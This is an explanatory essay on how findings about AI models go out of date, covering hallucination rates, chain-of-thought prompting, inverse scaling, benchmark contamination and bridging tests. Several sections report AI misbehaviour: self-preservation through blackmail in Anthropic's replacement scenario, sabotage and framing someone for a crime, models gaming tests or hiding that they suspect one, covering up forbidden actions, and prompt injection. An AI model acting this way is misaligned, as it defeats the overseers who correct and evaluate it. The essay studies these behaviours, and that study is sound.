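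The team concludes that invented citations "are not a temporary artifact of early LLMs" and that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. The first claim has good support up to late 2025, but the second is a prediction, and eight free models from one company are a narrow basis for it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law published in November, gives some reason to doubt it. When 33 models had to cite from memory, the 13 proprietary ones invented citations 0% of the time or close to it, while a group of small models built for Thai did so between 2.0% and 23.8% of the time. These figures can't be added to the American curve either, because the models were citing sections of statutes, not court cases. But they show that the strongest models of late 2026 can do far better than the free ChatGPT models of 2025 did on a related task.

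So the 69% no longer describes the models that most people use, and it never described how often a drafted brief contains invented cases. The advice that came with it, to check every citation, is still good. A lawyer needs all the citations in a brief to be real, so a low rate per citation can still mean a high risk per document. If each of ten citations has the same independent chance *p* of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10:

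| Rate per citation | Chance of at least one invention among ten citations |
|---|---|
| 25% | 94% |
| 6.57% | 49% |
| 1.23% | 12% |

Invented citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would make the real risks lower than these estimates. Still, few lawyers would accept a 12% chance of citing a case that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. They knew of over 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the count was still growing. That count alone doesn't show that models are getting worse, because it also grows when more people draft filings with AI.

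The advice would become unnecessary only if a lawyer knew that a particular model, used in a particular way, almost never invented or misdescribed a case. Dahl and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that a very general class of language models must sometimes produce false statements, which suggests that this can't be taken for granted. The proof will still hold for the next release, but it doesn't establish how often false answers occur. The rate could be one in two or one in a million, so it still has to be measured.

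### Asking a model to think step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, either by asking for them or by showing an example that includes them. Claims about its value belong in the mechanisms category, which Iacono rates "variable", and the evidence on them has varied a good deal.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested chain-of-thought prompting on four sizes of PaLM, a Google model. They placed one solved example before each question, with or without the reasoning behind its answer. Models with at least 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers set by training) did better with the reasoning on almost all of the ten tasks. On one logic task, the reasoning made every size nearly perfect. On several others, it made the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, do worse, probably because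 that model couldn't reason well enough to benefit. So even in 2022, the advice to use chain-of-thought prompting was not good for every model.

The gain was less dependable in some later tests. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, GPT-3.5 improved on two sets of puzzles, but all the models got worse on another. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments about robots with people's. When the researchers added "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 sometimes reasoned first, sometimes gave its score first and sometimes did not reason at all. When told that it had to give reasons before the score, it did so, but it still agreed with people less than it had without any request to reason.

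These studies used different tasks and prompts, so they do not establish a steady decline. The happy number test is a better comparison, because the same request helped GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot far more than its June snapshot. A prompting technique can apparently lose much of its value within three months, even when the model's name stays the same.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning probably helps less today, partly because many current models do so whether or not anyone asks. The 2022 experiment compared answers with reasoning to answers without it. If a researcher repeats it on a model that always reasons, both groups of answers come with reasoning, and the only difference left is an extra example or sentence in the prompt. A small gain in that test would mean that the request had become redundant, not that reasoning no longer helps. The advice in an old prompting guide can therefore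 go out of date because the finding behind it was right and developers built it into their models.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew more than eighty entries, and eleven tasks won prizes. Organizers and developers had tested these tasks on models with up to 280 billion parameters. A reader of those results might have expected the next, larger models to do worse still.

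Wei and colleagues repeated all eleven tasks on PaLM. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest.

| Result on PaLM | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores fell as models grew, then rose again | 6 |
| Scores rose throughout | 1 |
| Scores kept falling | 4 |

These tests used the contest's own prompts. Adding one solved example eliminated the steady fall in scores on the last four tasks as well. Scores on three of them fell and then rose, and scores on the fourth stayed flat.

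Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distraction. One prompt, for example, tells the model to treat numbers as text and not to calculate, then asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9. A small model can neither add nor follow the instruction, so it guesses. A medium-sized model adds the numbers, gets 1107 and answers 1, so it scores lower than the small one. A large enough model follows the instruction. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it, and the example comes from one of the four tasks on which even the largest PaLM had not recovered without help.

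Performance on a task can recover as models get larger and still be poor. The PaLM results often show that the trend reversed, but not that the model now does the task well. On several tasks, the largest model still scored about the same as the smallest one, or close to chance.

The trend can also turn for the worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest itself, describes this pattern for prompt injection, in which a text a model is supposed to process contains instructions meant to take control of the model. Resistance improved with model size up to a point, then declined. The researchers thought this weakness would probably keep growing with scale. Anyone who had tested only small and medium-sized models would have seen an improvement and might have relied on it.

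A trend across models is thus a claim of its own, and it can fail at the next model. The same paper discusses which model counts as next. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 reversed one of the falling trends, but the researchers were unsure whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as the earlier models. If it didn't, its good score shows that some large model can do the task, but not that size was the reason.

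### Why "AI" has no single error rate

Someone who wants a current figure for how often AI makes things up will find several, and they disagree. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test of 3,000 factual questions on which a model may admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" like this:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

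One measure of guessing is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The claim that AI guesses when it doesn't know was therefore fair for GPT-6 Astra but not for the two Gemini models on sale at the same time.

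The hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model gets right, so a low rate does not make a model the best source of facts. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. It also had the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) at 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, which gives it a high hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Someone who wants the most right answers would choose a different model from someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong ones.

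"Hallucination rate" also means different things on different tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement first gave Astra a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed later that day. Within a week, Artificial Analysis published its figure of 51%. A reporter could have quoted either figure accurately, but the two would have given readers opposite impressions of the model.

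Rankings change quickly too. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question incorrectly than correctly. In an earlier version of the ranking, GPT-5.5 led with 57% correct answers, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. None of the models that led then leads now. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not changed. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one has to check which version of the test produced each.

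### Working rules

Error rates and rankings changed a lot in these cases, which fits Iacono's ratings. The "variable" rating for mechanisms is unlikely to be wrong but is of little practical help, because it covers both the benefit of step-by-step prompting, which nearly vanished in three months, and the trouble with page references, which a newer model did not fix. None of the cases tests the rating for effects on people. The following rules are reasonable starting points.

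1. Keep citing a demonstrated ability, with the model and the date. Don't assume that a product with the same name still has it, because the company may have changed the model or restricted what it does.

2. Read "cannot" as "did not, in these attempts, with these methods, by this date". The stronger wording is justified when something outside the model blocks it, such as a missing database, and then only until someone supplies what is missing.

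3. Stop using an error rate or a ranking as a current fact once a successor or a major product change appears. The old figure may still be enough for a decision that would come out the same at a much lower rate. A lawyer should check citations at 25% and at 1.23%, but a company that can tolerate a few errors might automate a task at the lower rate and not at the higher one.

4. Keep relying on an error pattern as long as its cause is still there. If X confused tax years because it had memorized an old rulebook, a Helper that looks up the current rules may not. The exception is a specific, well-known failure, which developers may have trained away without removing its cause.

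5. Don't extend a trend past the last model tested, whether it is encouraging or alarming. A projection is more reasonable when an experiment has confirmed why the trend exists, but it remains a forecast.

6. Give findings about people more time, and check whether people still see the same thing on the screen. If users accepted X's wrong answers because nothing showed where they came from, the finding may not survive a version of Helper that links each answer to the tax authority's page. It may also survive perfectly well, if hardly anyone clicks the links.

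## Checking whether the behavior changed or only the test score

A reader who doubts an old finding will look for a newer score on the same test, but publication may have made that test unreliable. Once the 200 tax questions are online, X's developer may train the next model on similar ones, or the questions themselves may end up in web text used for training. If the next model then fails 5% of them instead of 30%, it may be better at tax, or it may only have learned these questions.

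A model's score on a test of conduct may also improve because the model recognizes the test. It can pass an honesty test by being honest only when it recognizes one, while its behavior in ordinary use stays the same. Recognizing a tax test isn't enough to pass it, because the model still has to know the answers.

A higher score on the old test is consistent with all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need new questions, tests the developer did not train against, or evidence that the model noticed it was being tested.

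### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of "agentic misalignment". The term covers harmful acts that a model commits against the wishes of the people it works for while pursuing a goal on its own. According to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary for businesses by the law firm DLA Piper, the researchers placed 16 leading models in invented companies and gave the models harmless goals, access to sensitive information, and tools such as email. The best-known scenario came from the document Anthropic had released with Claude 4, which Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. In that scenario, the model reads emails implying that the company will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

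The scenario leaves few harmless ways to stop the replacement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a response in which a model goes through its options. Top management has approved the decision, a colleague has already argued against it and failed, and the model can use only email. The model can still accept the decision, which is what Anthropic wants it to do. Claude Opus 4, then the largest Claude model, chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

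The 96% is the highest rate for one model in a situation designed to elicit blackmail, so it doesn't estimate how often AI assistants blackmail people at work. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid result suits that purpose, but people can easily repeat it without mentioning the test conditions.

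TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) mentioned the simulated companies, but stated the result as a general claim that, under enough pressure, "leading AI models will choose to perform harmful actions". DLA Piper wrote that every model tested showed some form of agentic misalignment, which covers more than blackmail and includes models that rarely misbehaved. Attaching the 96% figure to either sentence produces a claim about AI models in general that the figure does not support.

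### Training against the test

Anthropic's researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted alone and used tools. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might. Results from a scenario about sabotaging cancer research support this, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. A company that renames its Claude-based assistant should therefore not rely on a test that used the original name.

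The team first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios much like those in the test. The next table shows the average rate of misbehavior in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
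| The same, with the assistant also reasoning about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test and training on advice conversations did equally well on the test, but not on a broader automated audit of the model's conduct. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has no tools to misuse, so the model could not have passed the test by memorizing something close to it.

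The team also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That experiment started from a different version of the model and measured only blackmail, so the 19% doesn't show that this method works less well than the ones in the table.

### What the perfect scores mean

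Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has ever chosen blackmail in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, so these two models' good scores are weak evidence that they behave better in general. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training.

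Opus 4.5 and its successors did not get this training, so their perfect scores are stronger evidence that the behavior changed. The scores are still not conclusive, because newer models may have been trained on web text that describes the test. The team's experiments avoided this problem by using models whose main training had ended before Anthropic published the 2025 study.

The model may also have recognized that it was being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives this as the reason Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be "0% misaligned" in Anthropic's tests. This explanation and the one from training could both be true, since practice on thousands of staged temptations could well teach a model to recognize new ones.

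A model's written reasoning can reveal that it suspects a test, but a model may also suspect one without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models with a perfect blackmail score, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. The training does not guarantee accurate descriptions, so the team confirmed these cases with other methods. These are case studies, so they do not show how often this happens.

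Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Lindsey, also at Anthropic, is less optimistic than Kutasov and colleagues about how far alignment training carries over. He writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December 2026, after incidents in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His claim is a broad judgment, not an experimental result. The May experiments are more specific, but they mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Anthropic wrote both the audit and the training data. Both accounts can be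 right if good conduct carries over from only some kinds of training, and a reader would then have to look for evidence of it in each case.

Training against tests does not always fail in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents worked on several tests of each problem at once. Their best methods also improved results on a test they had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests may have made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one, but researchers also already knew how to measure these problems.

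The 96% figure therefore no longer describes current Claude models, at least on that test. Anthropic's later scores cover only Claude, so they aren't evidence that other companies' models have improved.

### A programming test that leaked

Exposure and faulty scoring both affected SWE-bench Verified, the programming test on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The test has 500 problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs checks that the model has not seen. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experts reviewed every problem. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it advised other developers to do the same.

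One reason was that models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

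This proves exposure, but not how much it raised scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test "increasingly reflect" exposure, and some evidence supports this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden checks required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. But without an estimate of the total effect, nobody can subtract it from a published score.

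The checks were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested for fixes that weren't part of the described task.

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16% of the test. If no correct solution could pass the checks on those 82, a model could score at most about 84% without cheating. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement. This ceiling is approximate, since some of the 82 may just be very hard and the problems outside the audit may also have flaws.

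Exposure to the problems raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so the final figure is hard to interpret. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the announcement may reflect better programming, better memory of the problems, or both. The earlier jump from 33.2% is harder to dismiss, and OpenAI still says the test was a strong signal of progress at first.

A score can rise when the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the test "Flawed", records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the computing environment, the limits on text length and the software that runs the models. When Epoch AI retested key models, their scores improved significantly.

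OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. When it probed models for exposure to that test, it found less, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI used the public part of the test, so the same problem could develop again.

### Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key can also become wrong because the world changes. One set of test questions, released in 2023, asks which country has the most people and lists China as the answer, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point.

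Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such errors in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Test | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated answers among these | Outdated answers in the whole test |
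|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

Jiang and colleagues report that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive answers were outdated. By these figures, fewer than 9% of all answers in each of the five tests were outdated, so omitting "time-sensitive" would greatly exaggerate the problem.

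The 64% figure is also doubtful. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If 63.8% of the answer key were outdated, the model would be right and the key would mark it wrong on at least 41.6% of the questions (63.8 + 77.8 − 100), but the paper reports 17.1%. These figures can't all be correct if they come from the same run. A copying error is possible, because 63.78% and 24.19%, the two ends of the reported range, also appear in the paper as another model's accuracy on the same two tests. The figures for the other three tests, 28% to 37%, are safer to cite, though they include some mistakes by the search program. Human reviewers judged its answers accurate in about 90% of a sample.

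Outdated answer keys penalize models with current knowledge the most. Across the five tests, GPT-4o mini lost credit for a correct answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, more than most of the smaller, openly available models. This lowers its score on the whole of TruthfulQA by about 4.5 percentage points, enough to reverse a close ranking. A model with web search might lose more, because it would find the current answer more often. A model's score on these questions can therefore fall as its knowledge improves, and a model that has memorized the outdated key will score higher than one that knows the current facts.

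### Checks a reader can make

The next table shows what each explanation for a better score predicts when someone looks beyond the original test.

| Evidence | If the behavior improved | If the model learned the test | If the model recognizes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh variants of the old questions | Results stay good | Results get worse | Results stay good while the variants look like tests |
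| Audits that the developer did not train against | Results improve | Little changes | Results improve if the audit looks like a test |
| Several different tests of the same behavior | Most results improve | Mainly the familiar test improves | Results improve on the tests that look like tests |
| Records of ordinary use | Problems become rarer | Problems continue | Problems continue |

A fresh variant should change the right answer as well as the wording. A reporter could change the incomes and tax years in twenty of the tax questions and have an accountant work out the new answers. If Helper still gives the old figures, it has probably memorized them. For a staged dilemma, the reporter could change the names, the company and the temptation, though the new version may still look like a test. If results get worse, the variants may just be harder, so it helps to try them on the old model too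 if it is still available.

The important facts about an audit are who wrote it and whether the developer had access to it during training. Two tests with different names count as one if they share questions or the same kind of scenario. SelfAware, for example, takes questions from older sets, including TriviaQA. Privately written tasks are less exposed, but outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them.

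Records of ordinary use are the best evidence that a model behaves well outside tests. They are also the hardest evidence to get, because companies hold most of them. Even with access, a small sample may miss rare kinds of harm. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even Opus 4.5's score of zero on their current tests does not guarantee safety in every situation.

Faulty scoring is easier to detect. If the researchers have published the model's answers, a reader can check ten that were marked wrong against the facts, including when each answer was true. If several are right, the score needs correcting before anyone compares it with a newer one.

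## Repeating an old test on a current model

When a newer model scores better than an older one did two years ago, the model may have improved, or the researchers may have used different questions, settings or graders. A bridging test repeats an old test on a newer model in a way that makes the two results comparable. Such repeats are rare; only 3 of the 40 publications in Iacono's audit had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model.

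### The procedure

Suppose a newspaper wants to reprint the sentence "Helper gets almost a third of tax questions wrong". The figure came from a test of the model X, but Helper now runs on X's successor, X2.

1. Write down the sentence that depends on the result, and decide what result would change it. The editors might agree to drop "almost a third" if the failure rate is below 25%. Deciding this first stops them from looking at the scores and then choosing whichever comparison makes the better story. The sentence also determines which questions to repeat. Iacono suggests a small subset that could change the conclusion, such as difficult cases or dangerous mistakes. A subset of hard cases can show whether a particular mistake persists, but it can't replace the 30%, which came from all 200 questions. Iacono leaves open how well such a subset would predict the result of a full rerun.

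2. Run X and X2 in the same week, on the same questions, with the original prompts and settings. This rules out differences in the questions, the prompts and the software around the models. If X fails about 30% again, the newspaper has reproduced the original result. If X now fails only 20%, something other than the model has changed, and comparing X2 with the published 30% would have been misleading. The testers should call X by its snapshot name, since the model behind a floating name may have changed. If X2's developer could have trained on the published questions, both models should also get fresh ones.

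3. Run X2 again with the best current elicitation, such as a reasoning mode, web search and a generous length limit. The comparison with X requires the old settings, but those may hold a newer model back. If X2 fails 18% of the questions under the old settings and 7% under the best ones, a test with the old settings alone would make it look much weaker than it is. The 7% can't be compared directly with X's 30%, because both the model and the settings differ. Giving X the same help, where it can use it, would separate the two effects.

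4. Mix the answers, remove the model names and have the same people score everything with one rubric. This rules out a grader's belief that newer models are better, and it also prevents a difference in strictness between the old study and the new one. The graders should score X's answers afresh, because the original marks may reflect a stricter rubric or an answer key with mistakes.

5. Report both results, whatever they are. If researchers publish a rerun only when something has changed, readers will overestimate how quickly findings go out of date. Iacono recommends leaving the original analysis as it was and adding the rerun as a dated supplement, even if the conclusion stays the same.

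*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another useful check: comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If the method finds a difference between them, that difference is noise. This can easily happen, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results.

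### How many questions are enough

Suppose X fails 30% of the questions again and X2 fails 18%, both under the old settings. For two separate samples of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

*d* ± 1.96·√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates, *d* is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions. With 200 questions each, the square root is √(0.21/200 + 0.1476/200), or about 0.042. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 percentage points either way.

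| Questions for each model | Interval for the 12-point fall |
|---|---|
| 50 | −5 to 29 points |
| 100 | 0 to 24 points |
| 200 | 4 to 20 points |
| 800 | 8 to 16 points |

With 200 questions, chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, though the real improvement could be small. With 50, the result is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a large improvement, so it doesn't justify reporting either progress or "no change". Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

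The formula treats the models' mistakes as unrelated. In a bridging test, both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing the models question by question takes advantage of this. Suppose X2 correctly answers 30 of the 60 questions that X got wrong, but makes 6 mistakes on questions that X got right. It then has 36 failures, which is 18%. If *b* is the number of questions that X2 fixed and *c* the number it broke, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the interval is

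(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96·√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

With *b* = 30, *c* = 6 and *n* = 200, this interval runs from about 6 to 18 points, which is a third narrower with no extra questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such question-level differences whenever researchers compare models. Pairing also reveals the six new mistakes, which are not visible in the averages and might matter more to a taxpayer than the thirty corrections.

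Even with pairing, a small test can be inconclusive. With 50 questions, X2 might fix seven and break one, again a fall from 30% to 18%. If fixing and breaking a question were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

Asking 20 questions ten times each also produces 200 answers, but they contain less information than answers to 200 different questions. If X gets a question about foreign income wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. In the extreme case, all ten answers to each question are the same, and the 200 answers contain no more information than 20. The true margin of error is then √10, or about 3.2, times as wide as the one calculated with the formula. This is a realistic concern, since *evalci* reports that correctly calculated standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

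Rewording a question ten ways creates the same problem. The simplest fix is to average all the answers to a question and count the average as one result. Repeats make each question's result less random, but they don't show how a model would do on other questions.

To claim that nothing has changed between the two models, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would consider unimportant, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to fall within that limit. If the limit is five percentage points and both models fail about 30% of the questions, two separate samples would need around 650 questions each, even if the observed failure rates were identical.

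### When the old model is gone

A bridging test requires the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn. An early case was Codex, a family of OpenAI models for writing code that many researchers used because access was free during the trial period. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users that it would end access three days later. After researchers protested, the company offered them continued access through a special program, which only delayed the loss of access.

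*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat an experiment on summarizing code. Most of the original experiment used a Codex model, code-davinci-002, and nobody could rerun that part. The team could repeat only a smaller comparison that used GPT-3.5. In the original experiment, adding extra information to the prompt improved the summaries in three programming languages. In the rerun, it helped slightly with Java but made the results for Python and PHP worse.

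A team examined 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 involved OpenAI models, and 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, but it partly reproduced the results of two.

Retired models affected five of the 18 articles, but 50 of the 85 had no usable code or data, so other researchers couldn't have rerun them even if OpenAI had kept every model available. About half of the articles with a badge certifying that their materials were reusable no longer met the badge's requirements.

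A reproduction can fail even when the original result was right. One article reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test 15 times and got between about 46% and 55%. The article hadn't specified the version of GPT-4, so the team chose the June 2023 snapshot. The gap of at least 24 points could come from a different snapshot, a difference in the setup or a mistake in the original, and the rerun doesn't show which.

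Results can also vary widely by chance. In another experiment, on finding security flaws, one measure ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 identical runs, and the original study had used only two runs.

### What saved answers and open models can replace

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Dipankar Sarkar asked models to describe the structure of prompts and checked whether they gave the same description twice. Ten of the fifteen models became unavailable between June and August 2026, but he had kept 293 of the raw answers, which were enough to redo several analyses without rerunning the models. He also used the saved answers to study a new question, comparing the descriptions with markings in the prompts, and found that about a fifth of the elements that models presented as copied from a prompt matched no marking there.

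The saved answers couldn't explain why one DeepSeek model had never returned a usable answer. Sarkar had first concluded that the model's whole family was inaccessible for this task. He later noticed that his program gave up after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for a model that reasons at length. By then the provider had retired the model, so he couldn't retry it with a longer limit, and he withdrew the claim.

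The ten models had disappeared from one commercial service but may still be available elsewhere. Sarkar had tested open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep running a copy. This is realistic for Gemma 3 12B, second in his ranking, but expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A private copy may also behave a little differently from the hosted one, because a service can run a compressed version or different software.

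| Task | Saved answers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score the old answers with a corrected key | Yes | Only by generating new answers |
| Compare old and new models question by question | Yes, if the prompts and settings are on record | Yes |
| Ask new questions or improve the elicitation | No | Yes |
| Repeat a test of the whole product, with its search and hidden instructions | No | No |

An open-weights model is no substitute for a closed model such as GPT-4, since even one of similar ability may make different mistakes. The best protection is to run the bridging test while both the old and new models are still available. Iacono therefore lists the retirement of a tested model among the events that should prompt a review, but the test is better run when the retirement is announced, because the two models can't be compared side by side after the old one is retired.

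Researchers can chain regular bridging tests by comparing X with X2 one year and X2 with X3 the next. Each added comparison increases the uncertainty. If both comparisons have a margin of error of 8 points, the margin for X against X3 is about 11 points (8 × √2).

### Programmers with and without AI

Repeating a test is harder when it involves people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found this with its trial of software developers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

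The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Defining the tasks beforehand avoided a problem with earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work. AI can increase both without developers getting more done. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

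| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so the trial is much stronger evidence of a slowdown than of the exact 19% figure. The simple difference between the average times was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for this.

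Becker and colleagues anticipated that people would overgeneralize the result. They listed conclusions that their evidence does not support:

- AI fails to speed up many or most software developers.
- AI fails to speed up people in other kinds of work.
- AI will not speed up these same developers in the near future.
- No better way of using the existing tools would have helped.
- Developers with much more experience of AI would not have gained.
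- These developers gained on none of their tasks.

They also looked for causes and found evidence for five: the developers overestimated how useful AI was, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A new model could quickly change how reliable the output was, but it would not make the developers less familiar with their code. The 19% figure was therefore likely to go out of date, but some of its causes were not.

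### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to rely on them.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
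| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The lower pay probably made people more reluctant. As a result, the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were underrepresented.

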